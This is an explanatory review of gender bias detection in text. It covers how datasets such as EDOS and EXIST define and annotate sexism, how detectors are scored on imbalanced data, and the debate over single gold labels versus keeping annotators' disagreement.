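# Detecting gender bias in text: annotation schemes, class imbalance and the limits of domain-specific benchmarks

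## What gender bias detectors look for and how they are scored

A gender bias detector is a classifier (a program that sorts texts into classes) that decides whether a text expresses gender bias under a stated definition. The text may be a social media post, a sentence in a job advertisement or an entry in an archive catalogue. Most detectors learn from examples that people have labelled, and researchers then score each detector on labelled examples it has not seen. The definition of gender bias therefore affects both what a detector learns and how it is scored. Definitions differ considerably between datasets, which accounts for much of the difficulty of comparing detectors.

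### Two meanings of one name

"Gender bias detection" can mean looking for bias that a text expresses, such as an insult to women or a job advertisement written as if all engineers were men. It can also mean looking for bias in how a classifier behaves, even if the classifier has some other task and the texts contain no gender bias. For example, *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) tested sentiment and emotion classifiers on more than a million social media posts whose writers had tagged their own mood, and found consistently higher error rates on posts by men than on posts by women.

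Research on bias inside language models has developed rather separately from research on finding hateful text. Dutta, Banducci and Camargo (2024), in *Divided by discipline?*, grouped computing papers on sexism and misogyny from 2012 to 2022 by topic and found that these two topics dominated but overlapped little.

Gender bias detectors look for biased text, and a detector's own unfairness matters when it makes it miss such text. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, found a similar problem in hate speech detection. They took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a published test suite for hate speech classifiers, and filled each with the names of seven groups in turn, changing only the group. All four large language models they tested scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers in each class. Even so, two of the models missed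 hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models also had to give reasons for their answers. One model missed the statement about women on 30 templates, and on 22 of these its reason denied that the statement attacked a group or attributed it to personal dislike, while for another group in the identical sentence it cited protected status. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

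To measure this kind of unfairness, researchers need texts that differ in gender and little else. They can generate these texts from templates. In *Towards Fairer NLP Models*, Sobhani and Delany (2024) instead select suitable test texts from the dataset itself, and they apply this method to hate speech detection among other tasks.

### Kinds of biased text

Most datasets target misogyny or sexism, but there is no agreed distinction between the two. The philosopher Kate Manne, whom Dutta and colleagues quote, argues that sexism justifies patriarchal norms by appealing to supposedly natural differences between men and women, while misogyny enforces those norms. Many computing papers use the words interchangeably.

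Dataset builders tend to distinguish misogyny from other sexism by its hostility instead. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) defines sexism as any abuse, open or implied, that targets women because of their gender, and reserves "misogyny" for expressions of hate. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (Gajewska, 2026) labels misogyny and stereotyping separately. Its misogyny label covers hostility, contempt and deep-rooted prejudice against women, while its stereotyping label covers comments that ascribe traits or roles to women without open hostility. Of 867 comments, 377 ended up labelled as misogyny and only 44 as stereotyping. *BiaSWE* (2025), a Swedish dataset, treats misogyny as a form of sexism that may be unintentional, and lists stereotypes among the categories of misogyny. A mild remark that women make better carers could therefore count as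 misogyny in the Swedish data but would not in the Polish.

Definitions also differ in how they treat the speaker and the speaker's intent. In the 2026 edition of EXIST, a yearly competition on recognising sexism in social networks, a meme that shows sexist behaviour to condemn it is still labelled "sexist", and another label records that the author meant to criticise. The codebook in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) requires abuse or negative sentiment towards women because of their gender, which would exclude most such criticism. Annotators using it must label the entry, not the speaker.

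A stereotype is a belief about what members of a group are like or how they behave. Doughman and Khreich (2022), in *Gender Bias in Text*, split stereotypes into those about social roles ("Senators need their wives to support them throughout their campaigns") and those about behaviour ("All boys are aggressive"). An annotation scheme that covers only abuse of women has no category for the remark about boys.

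A text can contain exclusionary wording without expressing an opinion about anyone. The best-known form is the generic "he", a masculine pronoun used for a person whose sex is not stated, as in "A programmer must carry his laptop with him to work." Nouns such as "chairman" have the same effect, and a word list is enough to find them. Pronouns are harder to classify because a detector has to work out whom they refer to. Doughman and Khreich count "John, a programmer, always carries his laptop to work" as unbiased, since "his" refers to a particular man.

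Gender-coded wording evokes stereotypes of men or women without mentioning gender. In *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*, Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011) coded more than 4,000 job advertisements for masculine words ("leader", "competitive", "dominant") and feminine words ("support", "understand", "interpersonal"). Advertisements in male-dominated fields used more masculine words, but feminine words showed no such difference. In their experiments, women found jobs less appealing when the advertisement contained more masculine wording.

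Later evidence on whether wording changes who applies is mixed. In a field study described by MIT Sloan, Emilio Castilla and Hye Jin Rho found that feminine wording in an advertisement was associated with only a marginally higher chance that a woman would apply. In *The Gender of Opportunity*, Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026) randomly assigned 1,898 advertisements to use either the generic masculine, which is still common in German job titles ("Entwickler", developer), or a form that includes women ("Entwickler:in"). Applications from women rose by about half in business and management, but the average effect across all three job categories was zero. A detector can therefore correctly identify gendered wording in an advertisement without showing whether it discourages anyone from applying.

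Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, use the definition of bias that depends least on offensive sentences. They count any statistical difference in how texts describe people of different genders, apart from openly gendered words such as pronouns and names. In Wikipedia biographies, they found that "romantically" and "emotionally" were unusually common on women's pages, and "presiding" on men's. A collection of texts can be biased in this way even if no single sentence is at fault.

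### One phrase under three definitions

Bashar, Nayak and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning for Bias Detection*, built a detector for workplace documents. They define gender bias as any attempt, conscious or not, to single out a particular gender. Their example is a sentence about an assistant who handles the "claims of veterans and their wives". They label the whole sentence as biased, presumably because "wives" implies that the veterans are men.

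Kirk and colleagues' definition gives a different answer. It requires abuse, and the phrase abuses nobody, so an annotator would label the sentence not sexist. (The annotator might hesitate, since their finer categories do take in stereotypes. But the phrase makes no claim about what women are like.)

The archive scheme in *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (2025) has a code for gendered roles, which coders attach to a stretch of text rather than a whole sentence. In a sentence containing "wives", for example, a coder would mark only that word.

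The last two readings are illustrations based on the definitions, not labels that either project gave this sentence. They show how a detector's score can fall even when it correctly applies the definition it was trained on. If a detector trained on the workplace data flags the sentence, the flag counts as a false alarm on a test set that follows the abuse definition.

### How a dataset is made

Kirk and colleagues first gathered 34 million posts from Gab, a social network that presents itself as a home for free speech, including far-right speech, and 42 million comments from 24 Reddit forums where they expected sexism. They cut each collection to a million entries, removed duplicates and entries that were empty or not in English, and replaced user names and links with generic tokens.

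The researchers then had to choose which texts to label. A random sample would have wasted most of the annotators' time because, by one estimate they cite, abuse may make up as little as 0.1% or 1% of online content, and sexism is only part of that. They instead used enriched sampling, which selects texts so that biased ones are more common in the sample than in the source. They picked 20,000 entries using six methods. Some searched for sexist keywords, others used scores from existing classifiers, and one looked for entries on which two classifiers disagreed sharply. About 24% of the entries were labelled sexist, but because of the enriched sampling, this is not an estimate of how common sexism is on Gab or Reddit.

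Other teams increase the share of biased text in their data through their choice of topic. Gajewska collected Facebook comments on posts about a media controversy over Anna Lewandowska, a Polish public figure, and nearly half of the comments contained misogyny or stereotypes. Doughman and Khreich searched the web for sentences that paired an occupation with a pronoun.

Annotators follow an annotation scheme, or codebook, which sets out the definitions, categories and rules for labelling. Most detectors need a single answer to learn from, called the gold label, so someone has to settle disagreements between annotators. Three trained annotators read each of Kirk and colleagues' entries, and an expert decided whenever the three were not unanimous on whether an entry was sexist. For *BiaSWE*, each expert labelled up to 50 examples before a workshop where they discussed their disagreements. Gajewska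 had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3, label every comment, and an expert chose between their labels where they differed.

Inter-annotator agreement measures how consistently annotators label the same texts. For two annotators, the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which is the share of texts on which they agree minus the share on which they would agree by chance, divided by the largest possible value of that difference. In Gajewska's check of 100 comments, GPT-5.5 and an expert agreed on 79, but kappa was only 0.60 because they would have agreed on a little under half by chance. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to larger groups, and Doughman and Khreich report an alpha of 0.75 for their nine annotators.

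Finally, Kirk and colleagues put 70% of the entries into a training set, from which detectors learn, and 10% into a development set for comparing versions and choosing settings. They held back the remaining 20%, or 4,000 entries, as the test set. All three sets come from the same sites and the same sampling methods, so a test score estimates how well a detector will do on similar text.

### Scoring a detector on 1,000 texts

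In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 texts, 100 are labelled biased in the gold labels, so the prevalence, or share of biased texts, is 10%. A detector flags 125 texts, of which 80 are labelled biased and 45 are not. A confusion matrix compares the detector's results with the gold labels.

| | Detector flags the text | Detector passes the text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label: biased | 80 | 20 | 100 |
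| Gold label: not biased | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

All the basic scores are calculated from these four counts. The last column gives the same scores for a detector that never flags anything.

| Score | Calculation | This detector | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (80 + 855) / 1,000 | 0.935 | 0.900 |
| Precision | 80 / 125 | 0.640 | undefined |
| Recall | 80 / 100 | 0.800 | 0 |
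| False positive rate | 45 / 900 | 0.050 | 0 |
| F1, biased class | 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 45 + 20) | 0.711 | 0 |
| F1, unbiased class | 2 × 855 / (2 × 855 + 20 + 45) | 0.963 | 0.947 |
| Macro F1 | (0.711 + 0.963) / 2 | 0.837 | 0.474 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.1 × 0.711 + 0.9 × 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.853 |

Accuracy is the share of all texts that the detector classifies correctly. It barely differs between the two detectors, because nine in ten texts are unbiased and a detector can get all of those right by labelling every text unbiased.

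Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are biased, and a detector flags 80 of them along with 45 unbiased texts. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are biased, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of biased texts that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%, which leaves 20 undetected. The false positive rate is the share of unbiased texts that the detector flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Although this rate is low, those 45 texts make up 36% of the flags a moderator has to review.

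Recall and the false positive rate can also be used to measure how unfair a classifier itself is. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026), a study of fake news detection, computes both rates separately for male and female variants of the same statements, then takes the larger of the two male-female gaps.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either of them is low. It can be calculated for each class, including "not biased". Macro F1 averages the two class scores equally, while weighted F1 weights each by the size of its class. If nine tenths of the texts are not biased, a detector that labels every text "not biased" scores 0.853 on weighted F1 but only 0.474 on macro F1. Kirk and colleagues ranked the entries in their competition by macro F1 to account for class imbalance.

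If a paper doesn't specify which version of F1 it reports, the score for this one detector could be 0.711, 0.837 or 0.938. The versions give closer scores when the classes are more similar in size. Gajewska trained HerBERT, a Polish language model, on part of the misogyny data and tested it on another part. Its F1 was 0.792 on neutral comments and 0.728 on misogynous ones, for a macro F1 of 0.760.

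### Three views of a trustworthy detector

All these scores treat the gold labels as correct, and researchers disagree about how safe that assumption is. Some have trained annotators apply one well-made codebook, whatever their own opinions, and give each text a single gold label. Others think readers disagree about sexism for reasons worth recording, so they keep soft labels, which give the share of annotators who chose each answer. A third group would build each detector for one kind of document, with definitions that suit the detector's users. These groups differ partly on whether disagreement between annotators is error or information, but also on whether a definition written for Reddit works for a job advertisement, and on how well a good score on one test set predicts performance on text from elsewhere.

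## The case for one codebook and one correct label

People who favour a single codebook worry that if annotators decide for themselves what counts as sexist, a detector learns from a mixture of definitions that nobody has written down. Its makers then struggle to explain why it flagged a text, and a comparison of two detectors partly measures which one better matches the annotators' own views.

Those tastes can differ a lot. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) examined 348 people who labelled English tweets for EXIST, each of whom read about 57. One annotator called 10.5% of their tweets sexist and another 93.0%. (Different groups read different tweets, so the tweets may account for some of that range.)

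The usual terms for this debate come from *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021). In prescriptive annotation, the dataset's creators write guidelines that set out one belief about what each label covers, and annotators apply it even when they disagree. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions, as in a survey. Röttger and colleagues do not rank the two, but they object to datasets that follow neither, because the labels don't record an interpretable range of opinion or follow a consistent rule.

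Prescriptive annotation suits a social media company that already has a content policy and needs a model to enforce it. It also makes disagreement useful for quality control. If two annotators apply the same rule and reach different answers, either one of them has made a mistake or the rule is unclear, and the team can fix either problem. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them.

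Röttger and colleagues tested how much guidelines matter by randomly splitting 60 annotators into three groups and giving everyone the same 200 Twitter posts. One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered that same question with only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among many annotators, was 0.78 with the detailed guidelines, 0.20 for personal opinions and 0.15 with the short definition. On these posts, the short definition produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions.

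### How Kirk and colleagues built EDOS

The fullest attempt at prescriptive annotation for sexism is EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism), the dataset Kirk and colleagues made for their 2023 competition. They define sexism as abuse of women because of their gender, including abuse that combines gender with another identity, such as abuse of Muslim women. Abuse aimed mainly at some other group does not count as sexism, but annotators could flag it separately. For 2,098 of the 15,146 entries labelled "not sexist", most annotators used that flag. A detector therefore can't do well on EDOS just by telling rude comments from polite ones.

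Kirk and colleagues drafted their categories from earlier research and then revised them against entries from the data. They avoided categories that depend on the speaker's motive, which is hard to judge from an isolated comment, or on the harm to the reader, which varies from person to person. The final scheme has four categories and 11 finer types.

| Category | Finer types | Sexist entries |
|---|---|---|
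| Threats, plans to harm and incitement | Threats; encouraging others to do harm | 443 (9%) |
| Derogation | Demeaning descriptions; expressions of disgust or hatred; dehumanising or sexually objectifying attacks | 2,271 (47%) |
| Animosity | Casual gendered slurs; claims of fixed differences between the sexes; backhanded compliments; condescending explanations or advice | 1,665 (34%) |
| Prejudiced discussion | Support for mistreating individual women; support for discrimination against women as a group | 475 (10%) |

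Random sampling would not have filled this table, since even on the higher estimate of how common abuse is, 20,000 random entries would include only about 200 abusive ones. The Reddit forums that the team turned to instead were of four kinds: those of incels (men who resent women for their own lack of sexual partners), of men who avoid women on principle, of men's rights activists and of "pick-up artists". From each of the two sites, Reddit and Gab, they then chose 10,000 entries by six methods:

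- 1,000 entries with at least one sexist keyword, such as a gendered slur
- 1,000 with both a sexist keyword and a topical word such as "she" or "girl"
- 1,000 spread evenly across the toxicity scores given by Perspective, a public classifier for abusive comments
- 1,000 spread in the same way across the scores of a sexism classifier that the team had trained on seven older datasets
- 1,000 on which those two classifiers' scores differed by at least 0.8
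- 5,000 picked by combining topical words with other Perspective scores, such as its score for attacks on someone's identity

Methods are mixed because relying on a single one would skew the data. If keywords alone had produced the sample, a detector could have done well by memorising slurs. Selecting comments on which the two classifiers differ widely helps find those that are toxic without being sexist, or sexist without sounding toxic. Even so, existing classifiers influenced the choice of 8,000 entries in every 10,000, so annotators probably saw too little of the sexism that those classifiers miss and that lacks the usual keywords.

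Nineteen women labelled the entries, three to each entry. Kirk and colleagues hired only women to reduce implicit bias in the labels and to involve the people whom this abuse mainly harms. Each annotator first had to pass a 200-entry test that covered all 11 types. They worked in fortnightly batches over two months, and the team used their feedback to improve the guidelines as they went. (The first and last batches may therefore not have followed quite identical rules.)

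Four experts (two of the paper's authors and two experienced annotators) settled disagreements over whether an entry was sexist. For the finer categories, they stepped in only when no two annotators agreed. *RA-DPO* (2026) reports that annotators split two to one on 22% of entries. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard, 2024) found that a simple majority vote would have matched the final label on 96.6% of entries. Together, these figures suggest that the experts overruled the majority on roughly one disputed entry in six.

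Kirk and colleagues also tested whether cheaper crowd workers could replace trained annotators. They gave 200 entries with known answers to 176 crowd workers, with seven workers labelling each entry, and took the majority vote. The crowd labelled 96% of the sexist entries correctly but only 4% of the others, because it called nearly everything sexist. Overall, its majority vote was correct on about 30% of entries, compared with 96% for the trained annotators' majority vote. On the 11 finer types, the crowd scored 14% and the trained annotators 72%. The comparison is a little unfair, since the trained annotators appear to have been hired based on their performance on the same 200 entries. But the gap is so large that selection alone seems unlikely to explain it.

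### What the best detectors missed

The final 2023 leaderboard for classifying entries as sexist or not sexist had 84 systems. The best system reached a macro F1 of 0.8746, and the median system reached 0.8322. Always answering "not sexist" scored 0.4310. Most teams fine-tuned small language models such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa on the labelled entries.

A fixed set of gold labels lets researchers identify the texts that every system misclassifies. The ten best systems all got the same 162 of the 4,000 test entries wrong. In 61.7% of these cases they missed sexism, and in 38.3% they flagged an entry that was not sexist. Kirk and colleagues note that animosity accounts for 41% of the missed sexism and threats for only 9%, which they attribute to animosity being implicit and threats explicit.

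The picture changes once the size of each category is taken into account. Threats also make up 9% of all sexist entries in the test set, so the systems missed them about as often as sexism in general. By this reckoning all ten systems missed around 17% of prejudiced discussion, 12% of animosity, 10% of threats and 7% of derogation. The hardest category was thus prejudiced discussion, in which a writer may defend discrimination in perfectly civil language. (The counts are small: about 16 missed entries of prejudiced discussion and nine threats.)

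Two of the authors then read 100 of the 162 entries and judged that the systems really were wrong on 76. Many of the missed entries seemed friendly on the surface. One was a backhanded compliment, "STEM ain't hard, wamans can do it too!", which sounds encouraging but insults women by assuming that anyone needed to be told. Another was a joke about a smart car that won't start when the wife is in the driving seat. It contains no insulting words, and readers have to know the stereotype about women drivers to understand it. The systems also missed slang, irony and less common insults such as "hag".

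The false alarms included counterspeech, meaning comments that object to sexism, such as a complaint that women always have to entertain men to avoid being attacked. Others were neutral descriptions of anti-feminist groups, or criticism of one particular woman. Such comments share much of their vocabulary with sexist ones, so a detector that relies heavily on vocabulary will confuse the two.

On the other 24 entries, the authors decided that the gold label was wrong. They count 17 cases in which annotators missed sexism and seven in which they labelled text sexist when it was not, but the percentages beside those counts are reversed, so either the counts or the percentages are wrong. Annotators had trouble distinguishing insults to one woman from insults to women in general. The authors thought "This woman is just stupid" should not have counted as sexist, because it does not attribute a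 trait to women in general. They also considered nine of the 24 entries borderline, because the correct label depended on missing context or on a slightly different reading of the guidelines.

The 24% error rate comes from the hardest entries in the test set. If it holds for all 162 of them, these label errors affect about 1% of the test set. There may be more among the entries that at least one of the ten systems answered as labelled. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports a higher figure for HateXplain, a hate speech dataset labelled by crowd workers. Two researchers reviewed 597 apparent mistakes by one model and found a problem with the label in 335, or 56%. The comparison is only loose evidence that trained annotators produce more accurate labels, because the HateXplain sample consists of a single model's errors and the other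 sample consists of errors that ten systems shared.

### What other codebooks count

EDOS covers abuse of women, but other teams have applied the same method to quite different definitions. *CORGI-PM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a Chinese dataset built around stereotypes, in which a sentence can be biased without being abusive. Annotators decide whether a sentence is biased and then how: through stereotyped activities and careers, stereotyped descriptions, or openly stated attitudes and norms. They also rewrite each biased sentence to remove the bias while keeping the meaning, for example by replacing a gendered pronoun or adjective. The stated total of 32,900 sentences seems to include these 5,200 rewrites, along with 5,200 biased sentences and 22,500 unbiased ones.

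Zhang and colleagues found candidate sentences by measuring how close the vectors for their words were to the difference between a language model's vectors for "she" and "he". Many of the unbiased sentences are therefore also about gender, which makes them useful counterexamples. But the biased sentences in the training set average 86 characters and the unbiased ones 54, so a detector could label some sentences correctly from length alone.

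Doughman and Khreich ask a much narrower question, whether a pronoun refers to a person of unstated sex. Annotators mark the pronoun and the word it refers to, then choose "biased", "not biased" or "avoiding bias". The last label is for sentences that use "his/her". The team began with 700 sentences about 29 occupations and expanded them to 3,510 by swapping pronouns, so that "his/her skills" became one sentence with "his" and another with "her", both labelled biased. This method takes little work and gives consistent labels, but it also builds the codebook's choices into the data. One of those choices is to treat "his/her" as unbiased, which someone designing a codebook with non-binary people in mind might well reject.

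Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondGender*, consider EDOS too broad in one respect and too narrow in another. They relabelled 4,800 of its entries under stricter rules and added comments from YouTube and a Chinese dataset. Under their codebook, a gendered slur is not sexist if it is used in connection with an event or misconduct unrelated to gender. In EDOS, casual gendered slurs are a separate type of sexism and account for 910 of the 4,854 sexist entries (19%). Kirk and colleagues give the example "Stop being such a little bitch", which Luo and colleagues' annotators would probably label as not sexist.

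The other change is a label for misandry, which they define as hatred of, contempt for or prejudice against men. Of about 6,000 sexist English comments, 954 are labeled misandry and 4,840 misogyny. Nearly half of the sexist English test comments about men are labeled misogyny because the codebook treats contempt for men who seem feminine as contempt for femininity. Some of its rules are debatable, such as the one that lists women's anger at their oppressors under misandry. But readers can see the rules and dispute them, which is the kind of accountability that Röttger and colleagues had in mind.

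Luo and colleagues report at least 93% raw agreement between annotators in a check of 300 comments, without correcting for chance. Their detection scores also need careful reading because the test used only sexist comments, most of which were misogynistic. ChatGPT reached an F1 of 0.87 on English misogyny, but Alpaca, an early open model, got 0.85 by answering "misogyny" every time.

A codebook can also have categories for the texts that detectors tend to get wrong. In *Beyond Binary Classification*, De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2026) labelled 828 Spanish-language videos with a scheme that subdivides both sexist and non-sexist content, with separate categories for counterspeech and for people describing sexism they have experienced. A detector can then learn from labelled examples of the kind of text that the EDOS systems wrongly flagged.

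De Grazia and colleagues also let annotators choose several categories for one video. In EDOS, each sexist entry has only one fine-grained type, so the label can't record that a comment both uses a slur and dehumanises its target. Pandya and colleagues had an expert review 100 EDOS entries on which annotators disagreed. The expert judged 76% of the disagreements valid, mostly because more than one label fitted. A single correct label is therefore easier to defend when annotators decide whether a text is sexist than when they decide which kind of sexism it contains.

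### When a language model applies the codebook

Labelling EDOS took 19 annotators two months, at £16 an hour, and they had to read a great deal of violent abuse. Having a model do some of the labelling saves money and means people have less of this abuse to read.

In *NBIAS*, Raza, Garg and colleagues (2023) used a model for most of the labelling. Their dataset covers many kinds of bias besides gender, in hospital notes, news, social media and job advertisements. Three professionals and two students marked biased words by hand in 20% of the texts. The team trained BERT, a small language model, on those texts and had it mark the rest in stages, while experts reviewed its output. Two reviewers then assessed the finished labels and reached a kappa of 0.78, which measures how well they agreed. Checking existing labels is easier than labelling texts from scratch, since a reviewer may let a plausible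 suggestion stand.

In Powers, Mavani and colleagues' *GUS-Net* (2024), models wrote the texts as well as labelling them. Mistral-7B, which the team chose for its lack of safety restrictions, wrote biased and fair sentences about a list of social groups. GPT-4o then labelled the words in 3,739 of these sentences as generalisations, unfair language or stereotypes. Powers and colleagues argue that labelling this way avoids the subjectivity of human annotators. But GPT-4o also has to interpret the definitions, and its interpretation may be no less partial than a person's.

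When the same model labels both the training and test sets, the test can't reveal errors that the detector shares with the labels. Suppose that, under a codebook, 100 of 1,000 texts are biased, and the labelling model misses 20 of them, all backhanded compliments. A detector trained on the model's labels will tend to miss such compliments too. If it finds only the other 80, its measured recall is 100%, although its recall under the codebook is 80%.

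GUS-Net is the clearest example. Its detector, another version of BERT, scored a macro F1 of 0.80 on sentences that Mistral wrote and GPT-4o labelled. When the team trained it on real news sentences, labelled by the same GPT-4o procedure, its F1 on the artificial test sentences fell to 0.05. Powers and colleagues attribute this to the narrow subject matter of news. Whatever the cause, the result shows that the artificial sentences differ greatly from at least one kind of human writing. The *NBIAS* test has a milder form of the problem. Its team split the data after labelling it, so most of the test labels probably began as suggestions from BERT, and the detector being tested was also a BERT model.

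Having people label the test set avoids testing models against labels that models produced, even if a model labelled the training set. Having an expert settle disagreements between two models, as Gajewska did for Polish, helps less, because nobody rechecks comments that both models mislabelled in the same way.

Current models are far better than BERT or Mistral-7B, but direct comparisons with experts remain scarce. The closest is Gajewska's check of GPT-5.5, which found a kappa of 0.60. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) compared models with individual annotators of Arabic comments in three dialects. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with each annotator 66% to 85% of the time. On the Egyptian comments, it agreed with each of the three annotators less often than MARBERT, a much smaller Arabic model, did. One Moroccan annotator labeled 35% of comments sexist, while the other two labeled more than half sexist.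 GPT-5.6 Terra agreed noticeably more with those two.

De Grazia and colleagues conclude that, on their Spanish videos, models rival human annotators at identifying subtle forms of sexism but struggle when several forms occur together and the evidence is visual. They also cite their earlier work, in which a fuller definition of sexism improved the performance of both people and models. This fits what Röttger and colleagues found with human annotators and suggests that a good codebook remains useful even if a model does the labelling.

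A model can give consistent ratings that are still wrong. *Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication* (2025) had several models rate the quality of arguments repeatedly. For every model, agreement between runs was higher than agreement between human annotators. Yet GPT-4o and Gemma 2, which had near-perfect agreement between runs, matched the human ratings less closely than Llama 3.1 did.

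### What consistent labels measure

Kirk's annotators and Luo's could each agree perfectly within their own group and still give opposite labels to the same slur. A recruiter who wants to remove the generic "he" from job advertisements could install the winning EDOS system, which has a macro F1 of 0.87. The system would flag none of these sentences, and that would be correct under its codebook. Agreement statistics cannot detect either mismatch, because they only compare annotators who follow the same rules.

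It is also unclear how much of the consistency comes from the written rules. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* gave British crowd workers the relevant parts of the original guidelines for EDOS and for a second dataset on misogyny. Krippendorff's alpha among the workers was 0.02, hardly better than chance. Their majority vote marked 406 of 1,200 EDOS texts as sexist, compared with 299 in the original labels. Careless work and difficult texts may explain part of this. But the alpha is far below the 0.78 that Röttger and colleagues obtained with detailed guidelines, which suggests that much of the consistency in EDOS came from Kirk and colleagues' screening, training and regular contact with annotators. If so, another team could not reproduce the EDOS labels from the guidelines alone.

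Training also passes on the trainers' outlook to annotators. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of sexism reflects mainly Western, English-speaking viewpoints and that other people may legitimately define it differently. One alternative is to take the definition from outside the project, as Samory and colleagues did by basing their codebook on psychological scales for measuring sexism.

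Supporters of prescriptive annotation can reasonably reply that they promised a definition of sexism that people can read, apply and criticise, not the only true one. That is enough for a company enforcing its own policy, because the policy is what the company means by bias. Someone who downloads a public dataset for another purpose is in a weaker position, because its definition may not match theirs. They would need to label a sample of their own texts under their own definition and count how often the detector agrees with those labels.

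## The case for keeping annotators' disagreement

People who label their own texts must decide what to do when they disagree. Kirk and colleagues sent split votes to an expert, who chose one label. Other researchers, often called perspectivists, would keep every vote. They think people disagree about sexism partly because their beliefs and experiences differ, so a split vote is information about the text and its readers.

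A majority vote discards annotators' disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* points out that a comment that two of three annotators call sexist gets the same label as one on which all three agree, and a detector that agrees with the third annotator gets no credit. Perspectivists also object that majority voting is unfair. Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, warn that it may silence minority perspectives. If one woman among six annotators recognises a remark that colleagues have often used to belittle her, five people who have never heard it can outvote her, and the detector then learns to label the remark as harmless.

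### How EXIST uses the votes

The largest trial of this approach is the EXIST competition, which has given teams the individual votes since 2023. Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Overview of EXIST 2023* that whether a reader finds something sexist may depend on gender, age and cultural background. They recruited 1,065 crowd workers, selected by gender and three age bands, to label 10,034 English and Spanish tweets. Six workers labelled each tweet.

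The 2024 edition of EXIST added memes, again with six annotators each, and the 2025 edition added TikTok videos. *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) reports that pairs of trained students, one man and one woman, labelled the videos, so the share of annotators who call a video sexist can only be 0, a half or 1. In 2026 EXIST dropped tweets and supplied recordings of people's brain activity, heart rate and eye movements as they looked at the memes and videos. Fasulo and colleagues found no significant linear difference between the brain recordings for sexist memes and those for other memes, and left the brain recordings out of their detector.

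Each edition scores detectors in two ways. In hard evaluation, a tweet or meme gets the label, sexist or not sexist, that at least four of its six annotators chose. The organisers leave out 3–3 ties, where annotators disagreed most. The published counts for 2023 imply 1,229 ties, or 12% of the tweets.

In soft evaluation, the detector gives a probability for each answer, and the organisers compare it with the share of annotators who chose that answer. Their official measure is ICM-Soft:

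ICM(s, g) = 2I(s) + 2I(g) − 3I(s ∪ g)

Here s is the detector's output, g is the annotators' votes, and s ∪ g takes the larger of the two values for each class. I is information content, which is higher for a level of agreement that few texts reach. If the detector reproduces the votes exactly, the formula reduces to I(g), while an empty output scores −I(g).

Plaza and colleagues also measured how much information a majority vote loses. They used a scale on which reproducing all the votes scores 1 and always answering "sexist" scores 0. A perfect copy of the majority answers scored 0.69. The best detector that gave single answers scored 0.57, and the best that gave probabilities scored 0.64.

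Detectors that do well in either the hard or the soft evaluation often do less well in the other. The team that took the top three places in the 2023 hard evaluation came 14th to 16th in the soft one. In 2025, the winner of the soft evaluation came no higher than 15th in the hard one. In the 2026 task of finding sexist memes, Fasulo and colleagues, who trained on the vote shares, came fourth in the soft evaluation and 14th in the hard one.

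### Training on a 4 to 2 vote

Suppose four of six people call a tweet sexist. Its hard label is 1, and its soft label is 4/6, or about 0.67. During training, the detector gives a probability p that the tweet is sexist, and a loss function measures how badly p fits the label. Training then adjusts the detector to reduce the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, where y is the label:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

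With the hard label, the second term disappears and the loss is −ln p. With the soft label, both terms count.

| Detector's probability p | Loss with hard label (y = 1) | Loss with soft label (y = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.54 |

The hard-label loss keeps falling as p, the detector's predicted probability that the tweet is sexist, approaches 1. Training therefore pushes the detector towards certainty, even though a third of the annotators did not find the tweet sexist. The soft-label loss is lowest at p = 0.67, so if the detector currently gives 0.90, training on the soft label lowers that number.

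Even a perfect prediction has a soft-label loss of 0.64 here, because the annotators disagree. Fasulo and colleagues used KL divergence, a related loss that subtracts this unavoidable part, so a perfect prediction scores zero. The detector learns in exactly the same way with either loss.

Munisamy, Raguveer and Kuila (2026), in *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026*, compared training on soft labels and hard labels in a more difficult task, classifying memes as not sexist, openly sexist or critical of sexism. Training on soft labels alone gave a normalised soft score of 0.312, against 0.142 for hard labels alone. But macro F1, which uses the hard labels, was 0.294 with soft labels and 0.348 with hard ones. Combining the two losses gave slightly better results than either alone on both measures.

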